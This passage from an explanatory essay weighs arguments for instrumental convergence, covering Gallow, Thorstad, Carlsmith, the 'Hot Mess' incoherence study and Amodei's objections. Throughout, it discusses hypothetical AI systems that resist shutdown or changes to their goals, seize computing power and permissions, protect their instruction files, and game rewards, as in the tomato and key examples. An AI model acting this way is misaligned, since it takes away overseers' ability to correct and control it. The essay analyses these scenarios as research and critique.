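Gallow proves that an agent making only one decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. So no option can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, because the agent must prefer it to all the others. He also proves that each of n options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. If one of four options is to let an engineer switch the agent off, the agent will choose it with a probability between 12.5 and 50 per cent.

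Within these limits, the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow shows this for numbers drawn from a bell curve. If an option leads to different outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its score is

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The score is 1 for a guaranteed outcome and falls as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Suppose the agent can have one outcome for certain, toss a coin between two others, or draw one of four more with equal chances. The scores are 1, 0.71 and 0.5, and the options have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. One of Gallow's illustrations has the same percentages. The chances differ because the value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. A guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option.

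This bias is slight, and it doesn't favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is more intelligent, so improving its own mind seems to leave more to chance. If the agent is very disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its death.

Larger biases can appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between tea and coffee, or adopt new desires that will make it choose tea. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and having tea, keeping them and having coffee, and changing them and having tea. If their values come from the same distribution, each is the best a third of the time. The agent will change its desires only when the last outcome is the best, so the probability that it keeps them is two-thirds. Gallow claims only that this probability is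 above one half. With ten drinks and the same assumption, the probability would be ten in eleven.

The agent in this example uses its current desires to judge what it will drink tomorrow. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, so an agent that cared only about the present could lack the bias entirely.

Keeping its desires helps the agent because its later choices will then follow standards it accepts now. The same reasoning produces a more general bias towards options that leave more choices for later. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize on each of five days and can accept only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will turn down the first with a probability of 80 per cent. With a hundred prizes, the probability is 99 per cent.

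### Russian roulette

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that an agent can lean towards having more choices without leaning towards survival. The agent can either end the game and certainly survive, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again.

Suppose there are at most ten rounds. The agent then has eleven plans, because it can take the safe option at any of the ten rounds or play them all. Gallow considers an agent that is equally likely to choose any plan and sticks to the one it picks. This agent takes the safe option in the first round only 9 per cent of the time, and its overall chance of dying is 53 per cent.

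Treating the plans as equally likely is a simplification, since the safer plans leave less to chance and a random agent should favour them somewhat. But the immediate safe option is only one of eleven plans, so it still has at most an even chance of being the best. An agent that chose in order to survive would always take it.

Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and he doesn't think the biases he does find make human extinction the default outcome. A plan to eliminate people might depend heavily on how they responded, which would leave a lot to chance. A future without them might also offer the agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. And although an agent that keeps its desires may resist people who want to change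 them, they may be useful to it in other ways.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If someone picks a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely choice than 456,034 because people favour round numbers, but it is still very unlikely.

### Do richer environments bring the effect back?

The roulette game is an odd test for a bias towards survival, because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing further to decide. In a richer environment, staying alive lets an agent do many different things that shutdown would prevent. The bias Gallow identifies towards options that allow more choices later then becomes a strong bias towards survival, much as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

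This reply works for survival if the futures differ in ways the agent cares about. But it doesn't single out dangerous behaviour, as Thorstad's Dreamland example shows.

An agent isn't more likely to choose an option just because it provides more resources, at least under Gallow's assumptions. Suppose an agent can take a job that pays $10 or one that pays $20, and will then spend all its pay on paperclips, cakes or books at a dollar each. Each job leads to three possible purchases. The values the agent places on these six purchases are independent, so an agent that likes 10 cakes is no more likely than any other to like 20 cakes. The agent is therefore equally likely to choose either job.

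Suppose instead that the agent wants as many as possible of one of these things, and nobody knows which. It will always choose the job that pays $20. The predicted chance of that choice rises from 50 to 100 per cent only because we now assume that an agent which wants something wants more of it. The jobs, the shops and our ignorance of what the agent likes to buy are the same as before.

Much of the disagreement between Gallow and the defenders of convergence depends on this assumption. Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples are nearly all goals with a simple structure, such as winning chess games or making paperclips. Gallow's method gives such goals no special weight, and he can fairly say that the orthogonality thesis doesn't either. But almost all the desires his method generates are so disorderly that nobody could describe them more briefly than by listing every outcome. A trained system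 has to store any goals it has in a limited number of parameters and apply them to new situations, so its goals presumably have more structure. In this respect, resources would probably appeal more to a real system than to Gallow's random agents.

### Training is not a lottery

Developers train a real system for particular work, which is another reason its goals would be far from random. Gallow assumes random goals only for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things.

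*MIRI's The Problem hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a post on LessWrong, uses this objection to accuse *The Problem* of faulty reasoning. *The Problem* is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The post gives the example of someone who is about to meet a stranger and wonders how many children the stranger has. The person reasons that the number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, a kind of whole number that computers store, and that more than 99.9 per cent of those are above a million. The person concludes that the stranger very probably has over a million children.

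The mistake is to replace specific information with something weaker that follows from it. In a less silly example, Bob is a vet. Vets can prescribe medicines, and people who can prescribe medicines can probably prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic, so Bob probably can. This conclusion seems reasonable only if we forget that Bob is a vet.

According to the post, the argument for catastrophe makes the same mistake. It starts with a system that can carry out a long, valuable project, such as building a football stadium. The system must pursue intermediate goals to do this, so it is goal-directed. Because of instrumental convergence, goal-directed agents in general tend to eliminate threats, so this one probably would too. But building a stadium doesn't require eliminating threatening agents. What matters is how likely a stadium builder is to do this, which may be very different from how likely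 goal-directed agents are in general.

One commenter replied that if nearly all goal-directed systems would eliminate threats and stadium builders mostly wouldn't, then stadium builders must be rare among goal-directed systems. If the chance of eliminating threats is 95 per cent for goal-directed systems overall and 10 per cent for stadium builders, then stadium builders can make up at most 5.6 per cent of the total, because a larger share would bring the overall figure below 95 per cent. The commenter found this implausible, because systems that carry out long projects are the standard example of things that act instrumentally.

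The post accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because the 95 per cent comes from imagining a vast range of possible agents, and systems that complete any particular useful project are a tiny part of that range. This objection seems right, and it applies to any figure that comes from counting possible goals. Developers choose from the systems they can train, among which useful ones are much more common.

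Other commenters thought the stadium was too easy an example, because a system that has to build one stadium can finish. A system that has to earn as much as possible from running a stadium never does, and it might try to make its tickets into a currency, or take over the rest of the economy and count the proceeds as ticket sales. If developers accidentally gave a system the goal of building stadiums, legally or not, it might threaten the mayor to get a permit. The author replied that these examples specify what the system wants, while the original argument assumed only that the system succeeds at a task. The fact that a system builds stadiums doesn't show that it wants them in the single-minded way that would make a slight error in its goal disastrous.

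A stronger objection is that developers can't simply specify a system that builds stadiums and does nothing else. They train a system until it looks close enough to that, then deploy it. By the post's standard, we should use the most specific information we have, but we only know that the system behaved well in training, which tells us less than knowing that it is a harmless builder would. Some systems that pass training might behave differently when they get an opportunity that training never offered.

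The post considers two ways a system could acquire more dangerous habits than its task requires. First, it might have to work while under attack and so need to defend itself, though it could resist hackers without resisting its legitimate operators. Second, a sufficiently capable system might pick up the general habits of goal-directed agents, even where its work doesn't call for them. The post finds some weak experimental support for the second possibility, but argues that it isn't needed to explain how an AI could build a stadium. Developers could combine many narrow systems whose behaviour they already understood, or train one system in a simulation and watch what it did there.

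A simulation accurate enough to teach a system the job should also reveal most of what the system would do on site. But as one commenter objected, nobody knows how to simulate a project such as eliminating all disease. The author thought this differed from building a stadium only in degree, since most of the work would still be recognisable science, negotiation and project management. That may be so, but the evidence from testing gets weaker as projects become less like building a stadium, and it would be weakest for the systems in Bostrom's argument.

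### How badly would training have to go wrong?

If developers train AI systems to have good goals, the case for catastrophe needs a reason to expect the resulting goals to be very different from the intended ones. Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad examines, includes such a reason. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also holds that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. He expects some of the agents with the wrong goals to seek power over people in high-impact ways, and expects this to grow until humanity is completely disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe.

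Thorstad concentrates on the two premises that rely on instrumental convergence: that it is difficult to build agents with the right goals, and that agents without the right goals tend to seek power. He concludes that the leading arguments for these premises don't show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but he doesn't claim to show that they wouldn't.

He mainly argues that misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and what people want from it, comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be dangerous in the way Carlsmith's argument requires, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that an amount it could achieve would matter more to it than that harm.

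Training can produce the wrong goals in known ways. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one simulated environment, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes was rewarded when few of them looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

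Thorstad thinks these examples depend on how simple the systems were. A language model is trained on text about almost every area of human life, and it can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

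This is good evidence that a language model needn't interpret instructions as literally as a badly written computer program would, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent. Someone who knows that bribery is wrong can still take bribes, and a model that correctly describes the right action may still have learned to act differently when doing so gets results. Thorstad's example also concerns an outrageous proposal that the model could recognise at once. A system that gradually gains permissions, each for a sensible reason, might never face a question that clear.

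Even so, he is right that the degree of error matters, and counting possible goals doesn't reveal it. Thorstad reads his own results as extending Gallow's, because both suggest that we can't predict dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions. Predicting it requires claims about how a system learns, what environments it trains in and how it is built.

### Is the thesis too vague to be wrong?

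Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* and recommends replacing the thesis with a framework better grounded in evidence. Arepo groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, most of which failed. The essay argues that the thesis has been defined so unclearly that it may never have been a real prediction about the world, and Arepo suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most favourable reading, Arepo argues, it is a much poorer guide to AI behaviour than a good general model should be. Arepo objects to recent uses of the thesis, including to explain the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

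The complaint about vagueness is fair for much of the informal literature, but "incoherent" is too strong. Turner, Tarsney and Gallow each define an internally consistent version precisely enough to prove theorems about it, but their versions differ from one another. Tarsney suggests that money and computing power may give an agent the kind of advantage that every agent with goals would want, whereas Gallow finds no general bias towards resources. Someone who says only that "instrumental convergence predicts" some behaviour could be relying on either result.

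A poor record for untested predictions is a reason to start with low confidence that a superintelligent AI will pursue these instrumental goals. But it is weak evidence, because how low depends on which other predictions we count as similar. An economist's prediction that most people will accept free money is also made without testing, and it does well in practice.

Arepo's more practical worry is that the thesis has a large, often unspoken influence on how likely people think an AI takeover is. The thesis can also mislead people about why a model seeks power. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give a model tendencies to seek power without any further goal. These might come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, or from a persona the model has adopted. The model might be excellent at narrow tasks with checkable results,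 such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step would help a larger plan. It could then successfully carry out dangerous steps in a bid for power that had no realistic chance of working.

An ideal agent of the kind that Gallow and Tarsney study wouldn't do this, because it would expect to lose more than it gained by trying. Taylor's scenarios illustrate a possibility without establishing how likely it is. But if they are realistic, a calculation of what is worth pursuing could underestimate the danger from a system that calculates badly. Grabs for access or resources also don't always support instrumental convergence, since habit or imitation might produce the same behaviour. An investigator could test for this by changing the system's goal, or making the extra access useless, and seeing whether the system still sought the access.

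### Limits set by the rest of the plan

Even if a system pursues control as a means to something else, it may do so quite differently from a system that values control for its own sake. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent pursues instrumental goals less aggressively than final ones, because the rest of its plan limits how it can pursue them.

Consider a system that has to produce a weather forecast by 6 a.m. and needs 40 hours of processor time, spread over many machines. If its final goal were to control as much computing power as possible, it would take every machine it could reach, including the ones that store the weather readings. But if it needs computing power only to produce the forecast, it has reason to take about 40 hours and leave the rest alone, because it also needs the readings, a working network and somebody to publish the result.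 If it finds a method that needs only 10 hours, it should also drop the subgoal of getting 40.

This is a good corrective to stories in which a system whose real goal is modest still pursues some resource without limit. It also supports Thorstad's point that systems can pursue such things to different degrees, even if the system has no moral scruples.

How much these limits protect people depends on what the plan needs from those people. The forecasting system relies on a power supply, hardware, permissions, weather data and the staff who can switch it off. It has reason to keep the power and data flowing, and to stay on good terms with the staff who repair the machines. But the forecast may not depend on the staff's ability to stop the system. If they lost access to the off switch but kept doing repairs, the plan could go ahead as before. A system guided only by its plan would therefore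 protect the staff's tools but have no similar reason to protect their authority.

It would have such a reason if it expected the staff to catch its mistakes, as in the off-switch game, or if they would withdraw their help when they noticed the change. Designers could also make the staff's authority part of the final goal, by asking for a forecast made by a system that the staff can stop at any time. That limit would last even when the staff were no longer useful.

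The limits also loosen when the final goal has no end. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each day that somebody will switch off the forecasting system by mistake. That risk is negligible for tomorrow's forecast. But if the system aims never to miss a forecast, the risk adds up to a 31 per cent chance of failure over ten years. Controlling the switch is still only a means, and the system would still avoid wrecking its own data to do so, but it now has a reason to put considerable effort into gaining control.

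Whether the limits hold can depend on how the developers divide up the work. Suppose the forecasting system delegates keeping its servers running to a separate program, without giving it any information about forecasts. Keeping the servers on is then the program's entire goal, though it is only a subgoal of the system as a whole. The program has no reason to release machines when the forecast is finished, or to let an engineer shut them down for repairs that would improve tomorrow's forecast, unless someone writes those limits into its instructions.

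## Which architectures meet the argument's conditions?

A program that keeps forecasting servers running would resist an engineer's repair only if it could foresee it and plan around it, which ordinary server monitors can't do. Whether a system pursues control, information or its own persistence therefore depends on its abilities as well as its goals.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists what has to be true of an AI before it would "go rogue", meaning that it would seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The list is partly an attempt to clarify the idea of instrumental convergence, which he thinks he left too vague in some of his earlier work.

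Carlsmith starts with agency. The AI has to be able to search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. Its planning also has to drive its behavior, which doesn't follow from the ability to plan, since a language model might be able to plan while some other process produces its output. It has to stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Its search also has to turn up plans that involve going rogue, so it needs to understand what power would do for it. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls this "strategic awareness". Roughly, a strategically aware system can work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

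The next conditions are about motivation. The AI has to care at least a little about causing outcomes in the world, and it has to care about them over a period long enough to both gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.

Finally, going rogue has to be the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would have to live on the run afterwards. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money under those conditions, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

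Suppose she values her job at 20, the money at 60 and getting caught at −40, and her dislike of stealing lowers the value of success by 15. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 40 = 2.5, which is less than 20, so she keeps her job. Stealing would be the better choice only if her chance of success were at least 71 per cent. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 45.

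Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why the classic arguments seemed so strong. In those arguments, a superintelligence can usually take over the world easily and in many different ways. It needn't worry about failure, and if it objects to one method, it can probably find another that it doesn't mind, so it needs only a slight preference for having taken over. Without that advantage, the details of its options and motives matter much more. Carlsmith thinks a single AI could plausibly gain such an advantage, especially if progress is very fast, but he doesn't think it's obvious. Other powerful AIs would probably exist by then, and people could use some of them to monitor the strongest.

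He expects AI agents to meet, or nearly meet, the agency and motivation conditions by default, because companies want systems that can run a business or spend a week on a coding project. He is less sure about the incentives. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future, though a task such as helping a company grow for five years needs a fairly long time horizon.

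His conditions suggest five questions to ask about any design:

- Does it choose what to do by planning ahead?
- Does its picture of the world include itself, its off switch and the people who run it?
- Does it care about results beyond its present task?
- Does it act consistently enough to finish a long plan?
- Does it have options that make control worth the effort and risk?

Carlsmith wrote his conditions for large bids for power, and milder behaviour needs fewer of them. A system can look up a missing fact without knowing that it is a computer program. But it needs some idea that its off switch affects it before it can deliberately protect the switch, and some idea that people can change its goals before it can deliberately protect those. So we should expect information-seeking in more kinds of system than deliberate self-preservation.

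### Planners and reinforcement learners

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly had in mind a planner that maximises expected utility. Such a system plans by definition, and it acts consistently because it evaluates every course of action by the same standard. Whether it meets the argument's other conditions depends on what its designers put into its world model and utility function.

Like an ordinary chess program, a route planner for delivery vans can't plan to protect its own server if its model contains only roads, vans and parcels. If its designers added the server and the technicians to the model and let the planner take actions that affect them, protecting the server would become another way to get parcels delivered. The planner would then have reason to seek all three goals, as far as the deliveries justified the effort. But if its objective covered only today's parcels, it would have no reason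 to prevent someone from reprogramming it after today's deliveries.

Some reinforcement-learning agents learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it, so they resemble the route planner. Others learn only which actions tend to lead to reward in which situations, and they can pick up the same behaviour as a habit. If Pac-Man scores nothing after a ghost catches him, training strengthens the actions that keep him away from ghosts. Such an agent could learn to block an off switch if people often pressed the switch during training and blocking it led to more reward, but it would have no particular reason to block a switch it had never encountered.

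Designers also limit how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent. Training is also usually split into episodes, and an agent can't raise its score in one episode by surviving into the next. The agent will most likely learn to stay alive until the episode ends. It is less likely to learn to protect its goals, because it would have to understand that training changes them.

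### Language models and the software around them

Developers first train a language model to predict each word, or part of a word, in a fixed collection of writing. The model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to what actually did. Its predictions can't change the text, so this training doesn't reward it for influencing anything.

Training therefore gives a pure text predictor no incentive to seek control or keep running. It might still write as if it had one when asked to continue a story about a computer fighting for its life, because a good continuation will probably show the computer fighting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives and "personas" from this stage of training. Carlsmith adds that the kind of agency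 he describes could in principle arise in a system trained only to predict text, even if its developers didn't intend it.

Most developers then train the model further by giving it tasks, such as fixing a bug, and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. At this stage the model's output affects its score. Training can favour reading the error log before editing the code, or getting permission to run a test, because these steps help the model finish the task. Training is less likely to favour persistence, because continuing to run after the task is over doesn't raise the score.

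The model might acquire broader tendencies anyway. On the usual account, a model that practises on many tasks where power helps will learn that power helps in general. Amodei describes this account but does not accept it as proof. The model might also come to care about outcomes further in the future than its developers intended. Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to be "harmless" and takes this to include preventing harm in the distant future.

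This stage of training has been growing. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), thought this should make people less confident in conclusions drawn from models that got most of their abilities from predicting text. The commenter added that an optimist could expect the resulting systems to plan for outcomes but have humanlike goals, because developers build them from models that imitate humans.

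Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. This software can supply several conditions that the model lacks on its own. The notes let the agent continue a plan from one call to the next. The tools let it inspect the machine it runs on, and may let it rent servers or change permissions. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents meet many of his agency and motivation conditions.

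An agent's persistence can come from the software around its model. Suppose a file contains the instruction "keep the shop's website online", and every hour the software starts the model afresh and gives it the file. Even if the model's goal is only to do its job in the current hour, it has a reason each hour to keep the website up, and perhaps to stop someone from deleting the file that will instruct the next run. Over a month, the agent as a whole would appear to have a long-term goal and to be protecting it. The goal is also easy to correct, because whoever controls the file can change it without retraining the model.

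### Services and populations

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that highly capable AI need not be a single agent. He described a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. One might design a circuit, another test it, and a third estimate what it would cost to make.

A service of this kind can plan well within its task, and may need a lot of information to do so. It has little reason to keep running afterwards, because it has no goal beyond the current job. Carlsmith agrees that splitting useful agency into more modular pieces might make AI safer, and thinks people could probably get a lot of valuable work out of systems that don't meet his conditions. But he points out that his argument still applies to an agent built from such pieces. If a company links a forecasting service, a purchasing service and a server-management service in a loop that tries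 to increase sales every month, the loop may plan, remember and protect its servers, even though none of the services would do all this alone. Customers would probably pay for such loops, because giving one instruction is easier than managing twenty services.

Persistence could also spread through a population of systems without being any system's goal. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of a program, and 1 per cent of them happen to restart themselves after a crash. Each month, 99 per cent of the restarting copies survive, compared with 90 per cent of the others, and the company replaces lost copies by duplicating survivors at random. The ratio of restarting copies to others then grows by a tenth each month, and the restarting copies are the majority after 49 months. This can happen even if the company didn't intend it and the programs can't plan or represent their own existence.

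Selection can also work in the other direction. If engineers delete every copy that is hard to shut down, they select for copies that shut down easily, or for copies whose resistance they haven't noticed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a blog post replying to Amodei, Zvi expects some AI instances to become misaligned and some of those to become fitter as a result. Amodei points out that AI systems vary less than people do, because companies use similar training methods and may build many systems on a few base models. This leaves selection fewer differences to act on, but it also means that many systems could go wrong in the same way at once.

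The table gives a default expectation for each design. Training for or against a tendency could change any of the entries, and so could building a system specifically to accept shutdown.

| Design | Controllability | Observability | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximises expected utility | Yes, over whatever its model and goal cover | Yes, when information could change its plan | Yes, if its model includes itself and its goal extends into the future |
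| Reinforcement-learning agent | Where training rewarded it | Where training rewarded it | Mostly as a habit within an episode |
| Text predictor | Only in imitation | Only in imitation | Only in imitation |
| Language model reinforced on tasks | Within the task | Within the task | Weak, unless training generalises |
| Language model with tools and memory | Likely on long tasks | Likely | Possible, including protection of its notes |
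| Bounded services | Within each task | Within each task | Unlikely for one service, possible for a linked system |
| Population under selection | If it helps copies spread | If it helps copies spread | Likely to spread unless people select against it |

### Does training make every system coherent?

These differences would matter much less if training gradually turned every design into the first one in the table. Omohundro expected self-improvement to do this, and his reasoning is known as the coherence argument. It relies on results such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem from the 1940s, which shows that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences between gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Agents that break these conditions can waste resources, like the driver in Omohundro's example. Training and competition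 select against waste, so the argument concludes that very capable systems will behave like utility maximisers.

One weakness is that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. It has no use for money or an intact power supply beyond what it needs to twitch. The argument from coherence to the three goals works only for a system with fairly simple preferences about the state of the world, and the theorem doesn't show that a coherent system has such preferences.

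Another weakness is that an agent can avoid being exploited without having complete preferences. The person who can't rank a career in law against one in music might swap a law offer with an extra £100 for a music offer. If she then swaps the music offer for the same law job without the £100, she has lost £100 for nothing. She can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, which doesn't require her to decide whether she prefers law to music.

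Developers are deliberately training AI systems to stay on course for longer. This is better evidence that some kinds of coherence will increase than the theorems are, because the theorems don't show that training must produce utility maximisers. If a system has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it finishes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent raises the completion rate to 90 per cent. A company that sells AI systems for long projects has to make such mistakes rarer or teach the systems to correct them.

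Being able to finish a long project is different from directing everything one does towards a single purpose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguished absolute coherence, the ability to combine many actions to get something done, from relative coherence, which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. The commenter thought Google was probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. An AI could likewise be inefficient and poorly coordinated overall but still able to carry out a dangerous plan.

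### The "hot mess" study

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning it will consistently pursue one wrong goal. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest animals, are often inconsistent and self-defeating. He also ran a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

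He later helped to test the idea on AI models. In a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right setting for a thermostat is 20 degrees. A model that always chooses 22 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that chooses 18 half the time and 22 the other half has no bias, because its average is correct, and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. The study's main measure is variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

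Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for the bugs, they recorded which tests each attempted fix passed.

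In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues took repeated attempts at the same question and split them at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support any of them.

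Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

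They also found that averaging several answers reduces the inconsistency. Using 320 answers per science question from o4-mini, they compared averages of up to 32 answers and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged. If squared bias and variance contribute equally to the error of a single answer, variance makes up only about 3 per cent of the error in an average of 32. An agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again, but it may be able to check its work in other ways.

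Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* disputes this, mainly because their measure of incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not whether it has goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it is almost always right. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

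This criticism seems right. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10 on some task, while a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. The larger model is more "incoherent", at 80 per cent against 25, but it has less than half the variance and would be much better at carrying out a plan. The measure also depends on which tasks are scored. An agent that wants more computing time might borrow another account in one run and remove a usage limit in the next. If the researchers score only the code it was assigned to write, its failures could look random, even though it was seeking more computing time in both runs.

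In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* now calls the measure "error-incoherence", though its abstract on the conference site calls it "incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues thought their tasks gave the models essentially the right objective, and they noted this as an important limit. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and bias from the faulty objective could dominate its errors.

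The study is relevant to whether a system acts consistently enough to finish a long plan. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, so any single answer would be weak evidence that it has a settled wish to survive. But the models date from 2025, and companies have strong reasons to make later ones more reliable over long tasks.

### Amodei's objection

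Amodei rejects the idea that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. In January 2026 he wrote that people who predict this mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks they assume that a model focuses obsessively on one narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by working out what would achieve it. He says Anthropic's research has found models to be far more psychologically complex. Later training mostly selects among personas a model has already learned, and it can also teach the model how to do its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals alone.

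The best-known reply is that the number of goals doesn't matter. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers describe a superintelligence with one goal only because it is easier to explain. An AI that valued each paperclip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000 would be just as dangerous as one that valued only paperclips, because metal, energy and freedom from interference would help it make all three.

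Yudkowsky is right about an agent that adds up its goals into one score and maximises it. But Amodei also made a claim about how models choose their actions, and an argument about the number of goals doesn't address that claim. A coding model could correctly predict that seizing more computers would raise its chances of finishing a program and still write the program without seizing them, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to do whatever makes finished code most likely.

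Zvi argues that a system that followed virtues or rules would also find power useful, and would seek it within whatever restrictions it had. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act close to optimally, as he says people do when they become expert enough in some area. The first point supports the claim that power is useful to many kinds of mind, but the restrictions could greatly affect how a system seeks it. The comparison with experts is less convincing, because a chess grandmaster may play nearly optimal moves without becoming any more single-minded away from the board.

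The disagreement is partly about which evidence should count. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes it as a culture clash. One side reasons about ideal agents and expects powerful AIs to be ruthless, while the other observes that humans and language models can behave differently. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* takes the first side, predicting that superintelligence will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent this. A natural argument for this view is that planning for outcomes works, so developers will keep trying to build systems that do it, whether or not those systems resemble today's language models. That is a reasonable forecast about developers, but it implies that whether a superintelligence is ruthless depends on its design.

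Amodei expects training to produce some strange behaviour that is focused and persistent, and some that is destructive. He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. A model might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extinction for its treatment of animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality and seek power for its own sake.

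This is close to Taylor's suggestion that a model could seek power because of a persona it has adopted. Other systems trained on similar text might share that persona, but we would have no reason to expect it in a planner that had never learned from human writing.

### Features to manage or faults to remove?

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals are features of advanced AI systems that people should manage, not faults they can expect to eliminate. He relies on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak tree grows and reproduces because of its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. Fourie treats an AI system as a very complicated artefact whose designers, trainers and users impose its purposes from outside.

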